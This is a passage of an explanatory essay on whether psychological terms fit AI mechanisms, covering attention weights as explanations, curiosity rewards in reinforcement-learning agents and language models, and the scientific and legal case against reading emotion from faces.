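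| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights on all four tasks, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three. The exception was anaemia, where the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the originals. Learned weights are therefore not arbitrary. The test shows that they mark words that are useful for the task in general, but not that the original network relied on those words for a particular prediction.

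Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the kind of explanation someone wants. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one reflects how the network actually reached its output. They thought attention could still provide plausible explanations. But they agreed that the adversaries should worry anyone looking for the one faithful explanation, so the two papers disagree less about faithfulness than their titles suggest.

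*Order in the Court* later challenged even the first test, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had found convincing. It compared a range of explanation methods and found that they often disagree with each other, so their disagreement with attention is weak evidence that attention is a poor explanation. This weakens Jain and Wallace's argument but does not refute it, because in their recurrent models, gradients and deletion agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either.

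### From reading weights to changing the network

A more direct way to test whether something matters to a model is to change it and see whether the output changes. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an early test of this kind by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of estimated importance and measured how soon the model's decision changed. Ranking words by attention weight combined with its gradient was a better way to identify the important ones than ranking them by weight alone.

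Some researchers still use attention weights as a partial explanation but add a check of this kind. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and weights each sentence of the case. The check is to delete the sentences with the highest weights and see whether the prediction changes.

Researchers who study how language models work internally now commonly intervene on attention heads. They record a head's output on one text and insert it while the model runs on another. If the model's answer changes, the head contributes to it. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues used such interventions to study how the small language model GPT-2 completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary". Among the heads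 that put a large weight on "Mary", some made the model more likely to write it and others made it less likely, so the weights alone could not distinguish the two kinds of head.

Interventions can mislead too. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that promoted "Mary", other heads partly compensated, so a head may matter even if disabling it changes little. Still, an intervention at least tests a claim about causes. Sofroniew and colleagues used interventions in the same way in 2026 to study the "blissful" pattern in Claude.

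### Comparisons with human vision

Another approach is to test whether the mechanism behaves like human attention. This is fairly easy with vision transformers, which cut a picture into small square patches and treat them like the words of a text, so a researcher can lay the attention weights over the picture as a map and compare it with where people look.

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention*, tested 11 models from five families. They first showed the models pictures with rows of shapes that alternated between two kinds, such as two colours or two sizes. In nearly all layers, the attention modules responded differently to the two kinds. Mehrani and Tsotsos had expected this from the attention formula, which gives a pair of image patches a high score when their query and key are similar, so each patch mainly takes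 in information from patches like itself. Psychologists call the tendency to see similar things as belonging together perceptual grouping, and they distinguish it from attention.

The grouping experiment does not settle the matter, because a difference between red and blue shapes could also mean that the module was selecting the red ones. Mehrani and Tsotsos also tested for pop-out. Each of 2,514 pictures showed a grid of items, one of which differed in colour, orientation or size. They took the strongest point on a model's attention map as its first "fixation", masked that point, moved to the next strongest, and counted the fixations needed to reach the odd item. People find such items almost at once. In the final layer, the attention maps of most models did no better than chance, even with 100 fixations. Mehrani and Tsotsos concluded that "attention" is a misnomer.

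In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained 36 vision transformers, half on pictures with labels, such as the name of an animal, and half without labels. The unlabeled training used DINO, a method in which one network learns to match the output of another, even though the first also receives smaller pieces of the same picture. They then showed the models video clips frame by frame, treated the peak of each head's attention map as its gaze, and compared this with eye-tracking data from 104 people who watched the same clips.

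The researchers compared the five best heads of each model with the human data. In the 12-layer DINO models, these heads were about as close to the typical human gaze pattern as typically developing adults were, with no statistically significant difference. All the models trained on labels were much further from it. Choosing the best five of 72 heads favours a match, but the researchers did so for both kinds of model, so it cannot explain the gap.

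The resemblance was weaker for cartoons and weaker still for nature films. Even the most human-like heads were focused on faces for 92 percent of the viewing time, compared with 65 percent for adults. In a clip of two boys talking, adults looked back and forth between them four times, while the heads stayed mostly on one boy. The models received each frame separately, so they had no information about movement, such as whose mouth was moving.

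Yamamoto and colleagues also found that the human-like heads responded to pop-out. They suggested that Mehrani and Tsotsos had missed this because the models they tested had learned from labels. That cannot be the whole explanation, since one of those models, a version of BEiT, was also trained without labels. Yamamoto and colleagues used only five artificial pictures for their pop-out test.

A difference in method probably matters more. Mehrani and Tsotsos averaged everything an attention module produced, whereas Yamamoto and colleagues looked at each head separately. In the layers that best matched human gaze, they sorted 144 heads into three groups: 24 concentrated on a point such as a face, 92 spread their weight over whole figures, and 28 mostly covered the background. Averaging all of these would hide the 24 that resemble human gaze. The 92 that mark out whole figures work much like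 the grouping that Mehrani and Tsotsos described. Both results can therefore be right, because most heads separate figures from each other or from the background, and in some models a few also pick out what people tend to look at.

Neither study tested whether a goal can steer the attention mechanism. Mehrani and Tsotsos argue that it cannot in these models, because information flows only forwards through the layers. Yamamoto and colleagues reply that one special vector, which collects information from the whole picture, sends its query to every patch and so works somewhat like a top-down signal, but that query does not represent a task. A proper test would use the same picture with two instructions, as psychologists do with people, and check whether the attention weights shift as human gaze does.

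### The idea and the name

The attention mechanism was a great success as engineering. It removed the bottleneck in translation and led to the transformer, the basis of today's language models. Psychology deserves only a little of the credit, because Bahdanau drew on an everyday memory of how a pupil translates, and building the model required no theory or data about human attention. Mehrani and Tsotsos also point to ConvNeXt, an image model that performs about as well as vision transformers without using attention. The success of transformers is therefore no evidence that people attend in the same way.

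The name "attention" did more harm when people interpreted models. If someone stares at a word and then gives an answer, it is reasonable to guess that the word influenced the answer. Readers carried this expectation over to attention weights, as they tend to with any of McDermott's wishful mnemonics. "Alignment weights" would probably have misled fewer people, because the phrase implies only a match between positions.

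In translation, that promise is also easy to check. A bilingual reader can see whether the weight for "zone" falls on "Area", as it did in the samples that Bahdanau and colleagues published. Jain and Wallace left translation out of their experiments because researchers seldom used the weights as explanations there. Researchers did so mostly in tasks such as classification, where nobody has a list of the right words to compare the weights with.

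## Does a reward for surprise make an agent curious?

The researchers who built "curious" agents cited psychologists, unlike the inventors of the attention mechanism. Most of these agents use reinforcement learning. Such an agent computes an intrinsic reward, often from its own prediction errors, and adds it to any reward from the task. An error still corrects the agent's predictions, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but it now also counts as a reward, so the agent learns to go where its predictions fail. Whether that is curiosity depends on what curiosity is in people.

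### Curiosity in people

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1960 that people become curious when they compare something with what they already know. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022) lists the properties Berlyne thought mattered, including novelty, complexity and conflict. Something is more novel when a person has encountered similar things less often or less recently. It is more complex when it has many parts that differ from each other. Conflict arises when something prompts incompatible responses. For example, an animal with fur and a beak might prompt both "mammal" and "bird".

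Berlyne expected interest to rise with these properties up to a point and then fall, in an inverted U. People with too little stimulation get bored and look for anything new (diversive exploration). People who face something very strange feel uncomfortable and try to find out about that particular thing (specific exploration). *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) points out that Berlyne thought diversive exploration had quite different motives from curiosity.

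George Loewenstein argued in 1994 that curiosity comes from a gap between what people know and what they want to know. People give up on a very large gap and don't care about a very small one. In 2009, Kang and colleagues asked people how curious they were about the answers to trivia questions and how confident they were that they knew them. People were most curious when they were moderately confident.

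Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, tried to explain why. In their model, a person's confidence c of knowing an answer grows with exposure h, the number of times the person has met the question:

c = 1 − e^(−h)

If the question will come up again with probability p, the benefit of a little more exposure is

p × e^(−h)

If all questions are equally likely to come up again, p is constant and people should be most curious where they know least. But in many environments, people are more likely to need what they have met often. Then p grows with h, and the benefit is proportional to h × e^(−h). This product is 0.09 at an exposure of 0.1, peaks at 0.37 at an exposure of 1, where confidence is 0.63, and falls to 0.07 at an exposure of 4.

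Dubey and Griffiths tested this on 298 people with 40 of Kang's trivia questions. Participants could reveal an answer by waiting ten seconds, and afterwards they took a short quiz for money. One group knew that the quiz would favour questions they had felt confident about, while the other knew that the questions would be drawn at random. The model predicts that curiosity will peak at middling confidence in the first group and fall steadily as confidence rises in the second, and Dubey and Griffiths report that the results confirmed these predictions. Whether curiosity peaks at middling confidence therefore probably depends on what people expect to need.

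### Schmidhuber's two formulas

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned curiosity into a reward in 1991, in two versions. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote, recount both. In the first version, the agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the prediction error, for example

reward = (outcome − prediction)²

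An agent usually makes its largest errors in places it has not visited, so this reward should send it there. In the second version, the reward is learning progress, the rate at which the error shrinks:

reward = earlier error − present error

The first version was not enough, as a small example shows. Suppose a room contains a coin and a button that opens a door. The agent predicts each coin flip as a number, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Its best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every flip. Any other prediction does worse on average. For example, predicting 0.7 gives a squared error of 0.09 for heads and 0.49 for tails, an average of 0.29.

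The button always opens the door, an outcome that counts as 1. The agent also starts with a prediction of 0.5, and after each press it moves its prediction halfway towards the outcome.

| Try | Prediction for the door | Error for the door | Error for the coin | Progress on the door | Progress on the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 |
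| 3 | 0.875 | 0.0156 | 0.25 | 0.0469 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.0039 | 0.25 | 0.0117 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets 0.25 from either object at first. The coin keeps giving 0.25 but the door gives less and less, so the agent flips the coin forever. An agent rewarded for learning progress presses the button as long as its predictions improve. Once they stop improving, neither object gives any reward, and the agent does better by leaving the room.

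Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows random static. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) explains it by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. More experience reduces epistemic uncertainty, such as not knowing what the button does, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real randomness like the coin's.

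Rewarding learning progress also fits the psychology better, since an agent earns no reward for what it has mastered or cannot learn. But progress is hard to measure. If an agent gives heads a probability of 0.7 and a coin lands tails and then heads, its squared error drops from 0.49 to 0.09 by luck, even though it has learned nothing. The agent has to average its error over many tries, and someone has to decide which tries count as the same activity.

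*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot that learned to move a ball by seeking out learning progress. The robot could move the ball only by pushing a joystick that steered a toy crane, and random arm movements almost never did that. Forestier and colleagues had the robot set its own goals, such as moving the joystick along a certain path, and practise the ones on which it was improving fastest. It learned to control first its own hand, then the joystick, then the crane and, within a few hours, the ball. Progress was easier to measure here than in a video game, because the robot received the positions and movements of separate objects, whereas an agent playing a video game usually gets only the pixels.

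### Agents in video games

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress in agents that learn from pixels. They went back to rewarding prediction error, but tried to keep irrelevant noise out of the predictions. In their example, an agent that had to predict every pixel would keep making errors as leaves moved in a breeze.

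Pathak and colleagues trained one network to infer from two successive images which action the agent had taken between them. This network needs to represent only what the agent's actions can change, so it can ignore things like leaves moving in the wind. A second network takes the first network's description of the current image and the agent's action, and predicts the description of the next image. The intrinsic reward is the squared error of this prediction, multiplied by a constant.

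Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a 3D maze of nine rooms, where the environment's only reward was 1 for finding a vest. An ordinary agent never found the vest when it started 270 steps away by the best route, while the agent with the intrinsic reward learned to find it every time. From 350 steps away, the agent with the intrinsic reward reached a perfect score in 66 percent of training runs, and a version that predicted raw pixels never succeeded. When they replaced the prediction error with random numbers, the agent never reached the vest even from the nearer starting point. The agent's success therefore depended on the prediction error, and an arbitrary extra reward would not have been enough.

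The team also trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30 percent of the first level and learned to dodge or kill enemies, probably because dying cut it off from new parts of the game. On another level, the agent reached an obstacle it could not pass. Further training then reduced the average distance it covered from 319 to 98. The team compared this to boredom, though only "vaguely". The word is only a label here, because boredom in Berlyne's theory makes people look for something else, whereas this agent's behaviour deteriorated when it had almost no reward left to learn from.

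In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used prediction error as the only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They withheld the signal that a game had ended, since an agent can score well in some games by learning to stay alive. With Pathak's method of describing images, the agent scored more points than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks produces patterns that are increasingly hard to predict and also happens to earn points.

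Burda and colleagues note that game designers design games so that players who look for new things also make progress. The agent's scores therefore reflect the design of the games as well as the merits of the reward. In a few games where seeing new things had little to do with scoring points, the agent did worse than random play.

In the same study, Burda and colleagues put a noisy TV in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Pathak's agent had earlier coped well with white noise over 40 percent of its view, but its actions did not affect that noise. In the maze, the agent's actions caused the noise, so Pathak's method no longer filtered it out. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal.

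Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed a fix in which the agent also predicts how variable the next observation will be and subtracts that from its prediction error. For the coin, the reward is then 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In small grid worlds with a television, their agent kept exploring, while one that used plain prediction error explored very little.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Much of this research focused on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must collect keys and avoid traps across many rooms. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) estimates that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

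*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) made progress on this problem with a reward that doesn't depend on predicting the future. A network with fixed random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to produce the same numbers. The agent's reward is the second network's error, which is small on images like those it has already trained on and larger on unfamiliar ones. An agent with this reward doesn't get stuck watching coin flips, because pictures of heads and tails both become familiar and the reward fades, even though the next flip is still unpredictable. This reward tracks novelty, in Berlyne's sense, more closely than surprise.

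The agent scored above the human average in Montezuma's Revenge and occasionally finished the first level. The team believed no earlier agent had beaten that average without human demonstrations or access to the game's hidden state.

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) then compared several intrinsic rewards using the same learning algorithm. The recent methods did not significantly improve scores in Montezuma's Revenge or in the wider set of seven hard games. In easier games, the bonuses sometimes lowered scores, even below those of an agent that explores only by occasionally choosing a random action.

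That result makes it harder to credit the intrinsic rewards with the earlier successes, because researchers had often changed other things too. The large-scale study improved on Pathak's results in Mario, for instance, but it used a different learning algorithm and trained its agents a hundred times longer. The maze experiment is better evidence that the reward helps, because Pathak's team used the same algorithm to train agents with and without it.

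### What these agents lack

Ady and colleagues compared such agents with someone who is curious in the everyday sense of "I am curious to know X". Their example is a reader of a novel who wonders how a splash of dark fluid got on a wall. The reader doesn't have the answer but can already think about it, because "dark", "fluid" and "wall" are familiar ideas. The reader can also plan how to get the answer, for example by reading on or asking someone who knows the book.

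From research on people and animals, Ady and colleagues draw five properties of this kind of curiosity:

- It is directed at a particular thing that the person knows they do not know.
- It ends when the person finds the answer.
- People voluntarily put themselves in situations that make them curious, for instance by going back to a good bookshop.
- It is temporary.
- Over time, its short episodes add up to coherent long-term learning.

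An agent with a reward for prediction error doesn't start with a question. It gets a reward whenever anything differs from its prediction, and it can keep getting rewards after it has seen the answer. A reader needs to read the explanation of the splash only once, but the agent in the room with the door still gets some reward from the second and third press, and it gets the same reward from the coin every time. The bookshop is the closest match, because reinforcement learning can give a high value to a place that has often led to surprises.

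Ady and colleagues also built a simple agent in a grid world to show that a program can have these properties. When the agent visits a certain location, it acquires a target, goes to the target and then stops seeking it. Over time it comes to prefer that location. Three of the five properties were enough for behaviour like the reader's return to the bookshop. But the designers decided where curiosity would start and what would satisfy it, so the agent did not have to detect a gap in its own knowledge, and that ability is probably the hardest part to build.

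### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Developers now train language models to reason by giving them problems with known answers and rewarding correct solutions. The models often settle on a few ways of answering too early. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (short for "curiosity-driven exploration"), compare the remedy to the curiosity of young children. They add a bonus for answers that are improbable under the model itself:

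bonus = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

Here p₁ to p_T are the probabilities the model gave to the T words or word fragments in its answer. The bonus is 0.11 if every probability is 0.9, and 0.69 if every probability is 0.5. A cap keeps the bonus from outweighing the penalty for a wrong answer. The bonus favours unusual answers among the correct ones, and the largest net penalty goes to wrong answers that the model gave with high confidence.

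Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and averaged its accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. When they used a strong curiosity bonus early in training and then removed it, the average rose from 48.2 to 50.6 percent, a useful but modest gain. When they kept the bonus at full strength throughout, the average stayed at 48.2 percent.

The bonus is also a strange measure of curiosity because it depends only on the model's own words. A model could earn it by phrasing a familiar solution in an unusual way. Amayuelas and colleagues (2026) make this criticism and argue that current language-model agents explore by chance instead of by curiosity.

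Dai and colleagues tested a second bonus that fits the idea of curiosity better. Several "critics" estimate how likely an unfinished answer is to earn the reward, and the bonus is larger where they disagree. With 16 critics, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6 percent. The critics predict whether the answer will be correct, which is something outside the model's own wording, and their disagreement shrank during training. Their disagreement therefore behaves like epistemic uncertainty, which further learning can reduce.

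### When is a language-model agent curious?

Amayuelas and colleagues propose calling an agent curious only if it meets four conditions. It must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes during the task, choose actions by how much they should improve the predictions, and keep the improvement after the text it was working from is gone. For open-ended curiosity, they also require the agent to choose for itself what to investigate.

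They give the example of an agent that studies a new material. An agent that explores at random generates many hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. A curious agent works out what each hypothesis predicts and runs the experiment from which it would learn the most.

One objection is that language models already learn from what they read during a conversation. A model that has seen the results of ten experiments may predict the eleventh better, even though its weights have not changed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet the first two conditions, but reply that the model does not choose its experiments for what they would teach it, and that it loses the improvement when the text is gone.

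The answer is convincing for the choice of experiments but less so for memory. A person with severe amnesia can still want to know what is behind a door. Lasting memory makes curiosity more useful, but it seems a poor test of whether someone is curious. The conditions also come from the research tradition that Schmidhuber helped start, so they are closer to learning progress than to a reader's wish for one particular answer, and none of them requires the agent to stop looking once it has found the answer.

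The proposal is useful because it includes tests. For example, an experimenter can offer an agent two actions that are equally good for its task, where one is more informative. A curious agent should choose the more informative action, and the preference should disappear when the experimenter switches off the intrinsic reward. A few systems come close to meeting the four conditions. One of them, WorldLLM, revises hypotheses written in ordinary language and looks for observations that it predicts badly. A version that used learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. Pathak's team had avoided the same difficulty in 2017.

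### Choosing goals and asking questions

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied what language models do without a curiosity bonus. They used a game in which players try to brew six potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player chooses a potion, guesses its ingredients in order and finds out whether the recipe was right. After the last round, there is a surprise test on all the potions. The 175 human players got nothing extra for learning more recipes, so any effort to learn them was largely their own choice.

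People brewed the right potion in 40 percent of rounds, compared with the 4 to 8 percent expected by chance, and scored 64 percent on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B were right more often than people during the game but did worse on the test. They had mostly repeated recipes they already knew. But Gemini 2.5 Pro got a nearly perfect test score and rotated through the potions, as many people did. Overall, though, no model behaved as much like any one person as people behaved like each other.

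An earlier analysis of the same human data concluded that learning progress drives people's choice of goals, and a mastered recipe offers none. GPT-5 and Qwen3 evidently chose differently. A lack of curiosity could explain this, but so could training that rewards success, which would lead a model to repeat whatever works. The models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. When Molinaro and colleagues had models reason step by step, the drop between game and test became smaller.

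Asking questions is another possible sign of curiosity. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, told models to write questions as if they came from a given country and compared their style with that of questions from Yahoo! Answers. This measures how well a model imitates the way people ask questions. It doesn't show that the model would seek the answers, because the model was told to write the questions.

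*What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) counted the questions that assistants asked in four collections of conversations and separated curious questions, such as "Why did this happen?", from practical ones, such as "What format should I use?". Curious questions made up 17 to 28 percent of the total. A language model sorted the questions and agreed with human annotators in 92 percent of cases on whether a question was curious. In one of the four collections, people had written the assistant's replies, so the figure for that collection does not describe language models.

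The study defines curiosity as observable behaviour and makes no claim about the models' inner states. Even for behaviour, "curious" is a doubtful label for some of the questions. "What assumptions are you making?" counts as curious, but teachers often ask it to make a student think. Users tended to write longer and more exploratory replies after curious questions than after comparable practical ones. This suggests that the questions may stimulate curiosity in the user, though the comparison can't establish the cause. An experimenter could test whether the model is seeking information by varying whether the answer is already in the conversation and checking whether the model still asks.

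### Which borrowed ideas did technical work?

Random network distillation turns Berlyne's concept of novelty into a number that an agent can compute from pixels, and the number falls as an image becomes familiar. The preference for middling difficulty corresponds to a reward for learning progress, which in principle solves the noisy-TV problem and helped a robot discover how to use a tool.

Engineers may not have needed psychology to come up with the idea of rewarding learning progress. Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991, three years before Loewenstein's theory and 18 years before Kang's trivia experiment. Berlyne's inverted U was available, but the failure of plain prediction error as a reward in random environments was reason enough to change the formula. Psychologists and engineers may have reached similar ideas because a learner with limited time does badly if it spends that time on things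 it already knows or can never learn.

By curiosity, people usually mean the wish for a particular answer, but that idea, like conflict, had little influence on the game-playing agents. In CDE, the comparison with children only provides a name for the bonus on improbable answers. If Dai and colleagues had given the bonus an arbitrary name such as G0034, the model would have gained the same 2.4 points, but nobody would have supposed that it wanted to find something out.

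## Can a machine read emotion from a face?

Engineers tried to build curiosity into their programs, but with emotion, many have tried to measure it in people. A facial emotion recognition program takes a picture of a face and returns a word such as "angry". Its designers needed a list of emotions and a rule for matching faces to them, and psychology seemed to supply both.

### From Ekman's photographs to a set of labels

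The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that people everywhere share a few basic emotions, namely happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. *From seeing to showing* explains in its history of the field that more complex emotions are combinations of these. Each basic emotion has a typical facial expression. Angry people, for instance, furrow their brows, widen their eyes and tighten their lips.

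Ekman's best-known evidence came from small societies with little exposure to the West. Around 1970, Ekman and colleagues showed photographs of posed faces to people such as the Fore of Papua New Guinea. Participants matched each face to an emotion word or a short story, mostly as the theory predicted. In another study, Fore people posed the emotions themselves, and 34 American students tried to identify each one from six options. The students were right for 73 percent of the happy poses and 51 percent of the angry ones, but only 18 percent of the fearful ones, about what chance would produce.

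Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, found that such results depend heavily on the options participants are given. A participant who can choose only among six emotions cannot call a scowling face "puzzled". When experimenters have offered "puzzled" or "determined", people have often chosen them. Ekman's co-author Sorenson later wrote that when a participant said something like "she is just looking", the researchers asked for an emotion term instead.

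Later studies in small societies gave the theory less support. Trobriand Islanders saw a threat to attack in the wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to show fear. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania matched faces to stories better than chance only when the right and wrong faces differed in how pleasant they looked.

People in industrialised countries usually agree on which emotion label fits a face. A 2002 analysis pooled 87 experiments with more than 22,000 participants. They chose the expected label 72 to 93 percent of the time for faces from their own culture, depending on the emotion, and 58 to 88 percent of the time for faces from other cultures. But 95 percent of the experiments used posed faces, and nearly all gave participants a list of emotions to choose from.

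Rosalind Picard's 1997 book *Affective Computing* named the effort to build computers that recognise and respond to emotion. An image classifier needs a short, fixed list of labels, and Ekman's theory happened to provide one. Researchers built datasets around this list by asking actors to pose the emotions or asking people to label faces from the web, often adding a "neutral" category to make seven. For example, in CREMA-D, a video collection used in *Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication* (2025), 91 actors portray anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral state. Such datasets built in the theory's claims about human nature by treating its categories as the correct answers. Microsoft told customers of its Emotion API that the emotions on its list were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

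### From a label to a claim about a feeling

The usual argument for such a product has four steps:

1. An actor poses anger, or someone looks at a photograph and guesses that the person is angry. The picture gets the label "angry".
2. A network trains on many labelled pictures until it can reproduce the labels.
3. On new pictures, the network's answers match the labels, say, 95 percent of the time.
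4. The network calls a job applicant's face angry, and the employer concludes that the applicant is angry.

The 95 percent figure doesn't measure the last step, from the expression to the feeling. The actor was probably not angry, and the labeller never learned what the person in the photograph felt, so no picture in the dataset comes with evidence of a feeling. Even a network that scored 100 percent would only have learned which faces people call angry. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend reading "accuracy" in such studies as "agreement". Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) similarly note in *The emotion–facial expression link* that developers of several recognition tools took the link between feelings and faces for granted while psychologists were still debating it.

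Describing a face's movements is a more modest task than reading emotion from them. Ekman and Wallace Friesen published a coding system for this in 1978, in which "action unit 4" means lowered brows, whatever the reason. By 2019, software agreed with trained human coders more than 90 percent of the time on posed, well-lit faces. On everyday pictures in a 2017 competition, agreement was below 83 percent. Newer software may do better, but even perfect detection of lowered brows would not show why someone lowered them.

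### What does a scowl tell you?

Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 findings to test whether a person's emotion can be inferred from their face. The findings covered adults, infants and people blind from birth, in large and small societies. The review asked how often the expected expression appears when someone has the emotion, which it calls reliability, and how rarely it appears otherwise, which it calls specificity. "Reliability" here means a hit rate, not the consistency of a measure. The review also asked whether the results hold across cultures and situations, and whether researchers had independent evidence of the emotion.

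People often feel an emotion without making the face expected for it. One analysis pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants and found that, on average, people made the expected face in 22 percent of emotional episodes, with averages for single emotions between 11 and 35 percent. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced the smile that supposedly marks real happiness. All eight smilers in the smaller study were interacting with someone at the time.

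Published summaries disagree about how often people scowl when they are angry. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett puts it at approximately 25 percent. An article in Scientific American gives about 35 percent, which includes people who make only some of the movements of a scowl. People also scowl sometimes when they are not angry, for example when concentrating, but few studies report how often, so that rate is mostly unknown.

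An employer who sees a scowl needs to know the probability of anger given a scowl, which depends on both rates and on how common anger is:

P(angry | scowl) = P(scowl | angry) × P(angry) / P(scowl)

Suppose a camera records 1,000 moments at a workplace, people are angry in 100 of them, and the software detects every scowl without error. If people scowl in 35 percent of angry moments, 35 of those 100 include a scowl. The result also depends on the missing number, how often people scowl when they are not angry, so the table shows the result under three assumptions about it.

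| Assumed rate of scowling when not angry | Scowls in anger | Other scowls | Share of scowls that come from anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35 | 9 | 80% |
| 5% | 35 | 45 | 44% |
| 10% | 35 | 90 | 28% |

Under the middle assumption, the software would be wrong about more than half of the people it called angry, and it would miss 65 of the 100 angry moments. If people were angry only 2 percent of the time, 7 of the 56 scowls, or one in eight, would come from anger. Improving the software could not change these figures, because the example already assumes it detects scowls perfectly.

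People easily confuse the probability that an angry person scowls with the probability that a scowling person is angry. The AI newsletter article *What's Not Written on Your Face* reported that a scowl "indicates anger only 30 percent of the time", but the 30 percent figure is how often angry people scowl. A diagram in Barrett and colleagues' own review makes the same mistake by defining positive predictive value, the share of scowls that come from anger, as the probability that an angry person is scowling.

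### The defence of basic emotions

Defenders of Ekman's theory reply that critics understate a strong result. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies of how often emotions occur with their predicted facial expressions. They found an average effect of only 0.13 when they counted full expressions, and concluded that there is no meaningful association. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, a 2023 comment on their analysis, argues that the same data show a substantial association, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76 percent of pooled effects in personality and social psychology.

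This is a fair objection to the claim that faces are unrelated to feelings, but Barrett and colleagues do not make that claim. They found that most of the predicted faces occur more often than chance. But an effect can be large by the standards of social psychology and still be too weak for judging individuals. In the middle row of the table, a scowl raises the probability of anger from 10 to 44 percent, so an employer who assumed that a scowling person was angry would be wrong more than half the time.

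Defenders also point out that their theory never required every angry person to scowl. People may hide their anger out of politeness, or follow local customs about what to show. If so, the theory could be consistent with the low hit rates, but the software would still fail to detect hidden anger, because a camera records only the expression a person shows.

The evidence is also uneven across emotions. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013) reports that several laboratory studies found a close link between amusement and smiling, but that evidence on anger, fear and sadness was very limited. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* later analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Ekman's six faces may therefore describe a real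 relationship between expression and emotion too crudely. A product that uses a richer description would still need to report its error rate for individual people.

### Withdrawals and bans

Some companies have dropped the feature. HireVue, which sells software for assessing recorded job interviews, announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire its face-analysis service's tools for inferring emotional states.

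The European Union's AI Act went further. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, at work and in education, except for medical or safety purposes. The European Commission's *Recital 44* page gives the lawmakers' reasons, which include "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Barrett and colleagues had listed the same three shortcomings, almost word for word. The recital adds that such systems can discriminate and intrude on people's rights, and that employers and schools have power over the people they observe.

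The scientific objection also applies to the exempt systems, because a scowl is no more reliable as a sign of anger when the system is used for safety. The exceptions make more sense as a judgement that the possible benefits of these uses outweigh the intrusion.

The ban is also narrower than it may sound. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that it apparently covers emotions but not intentions, although the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes both. The ban does not apply to a shop that analyses its customers' emotions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* discusses how the Act distinguishes emotions from physical states and from "readily apparent" expressions. An employer's software may therefore detect a scowl but not infer anger from it, which puts the legal limit roughly where the case for the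 software's accuracy fails.

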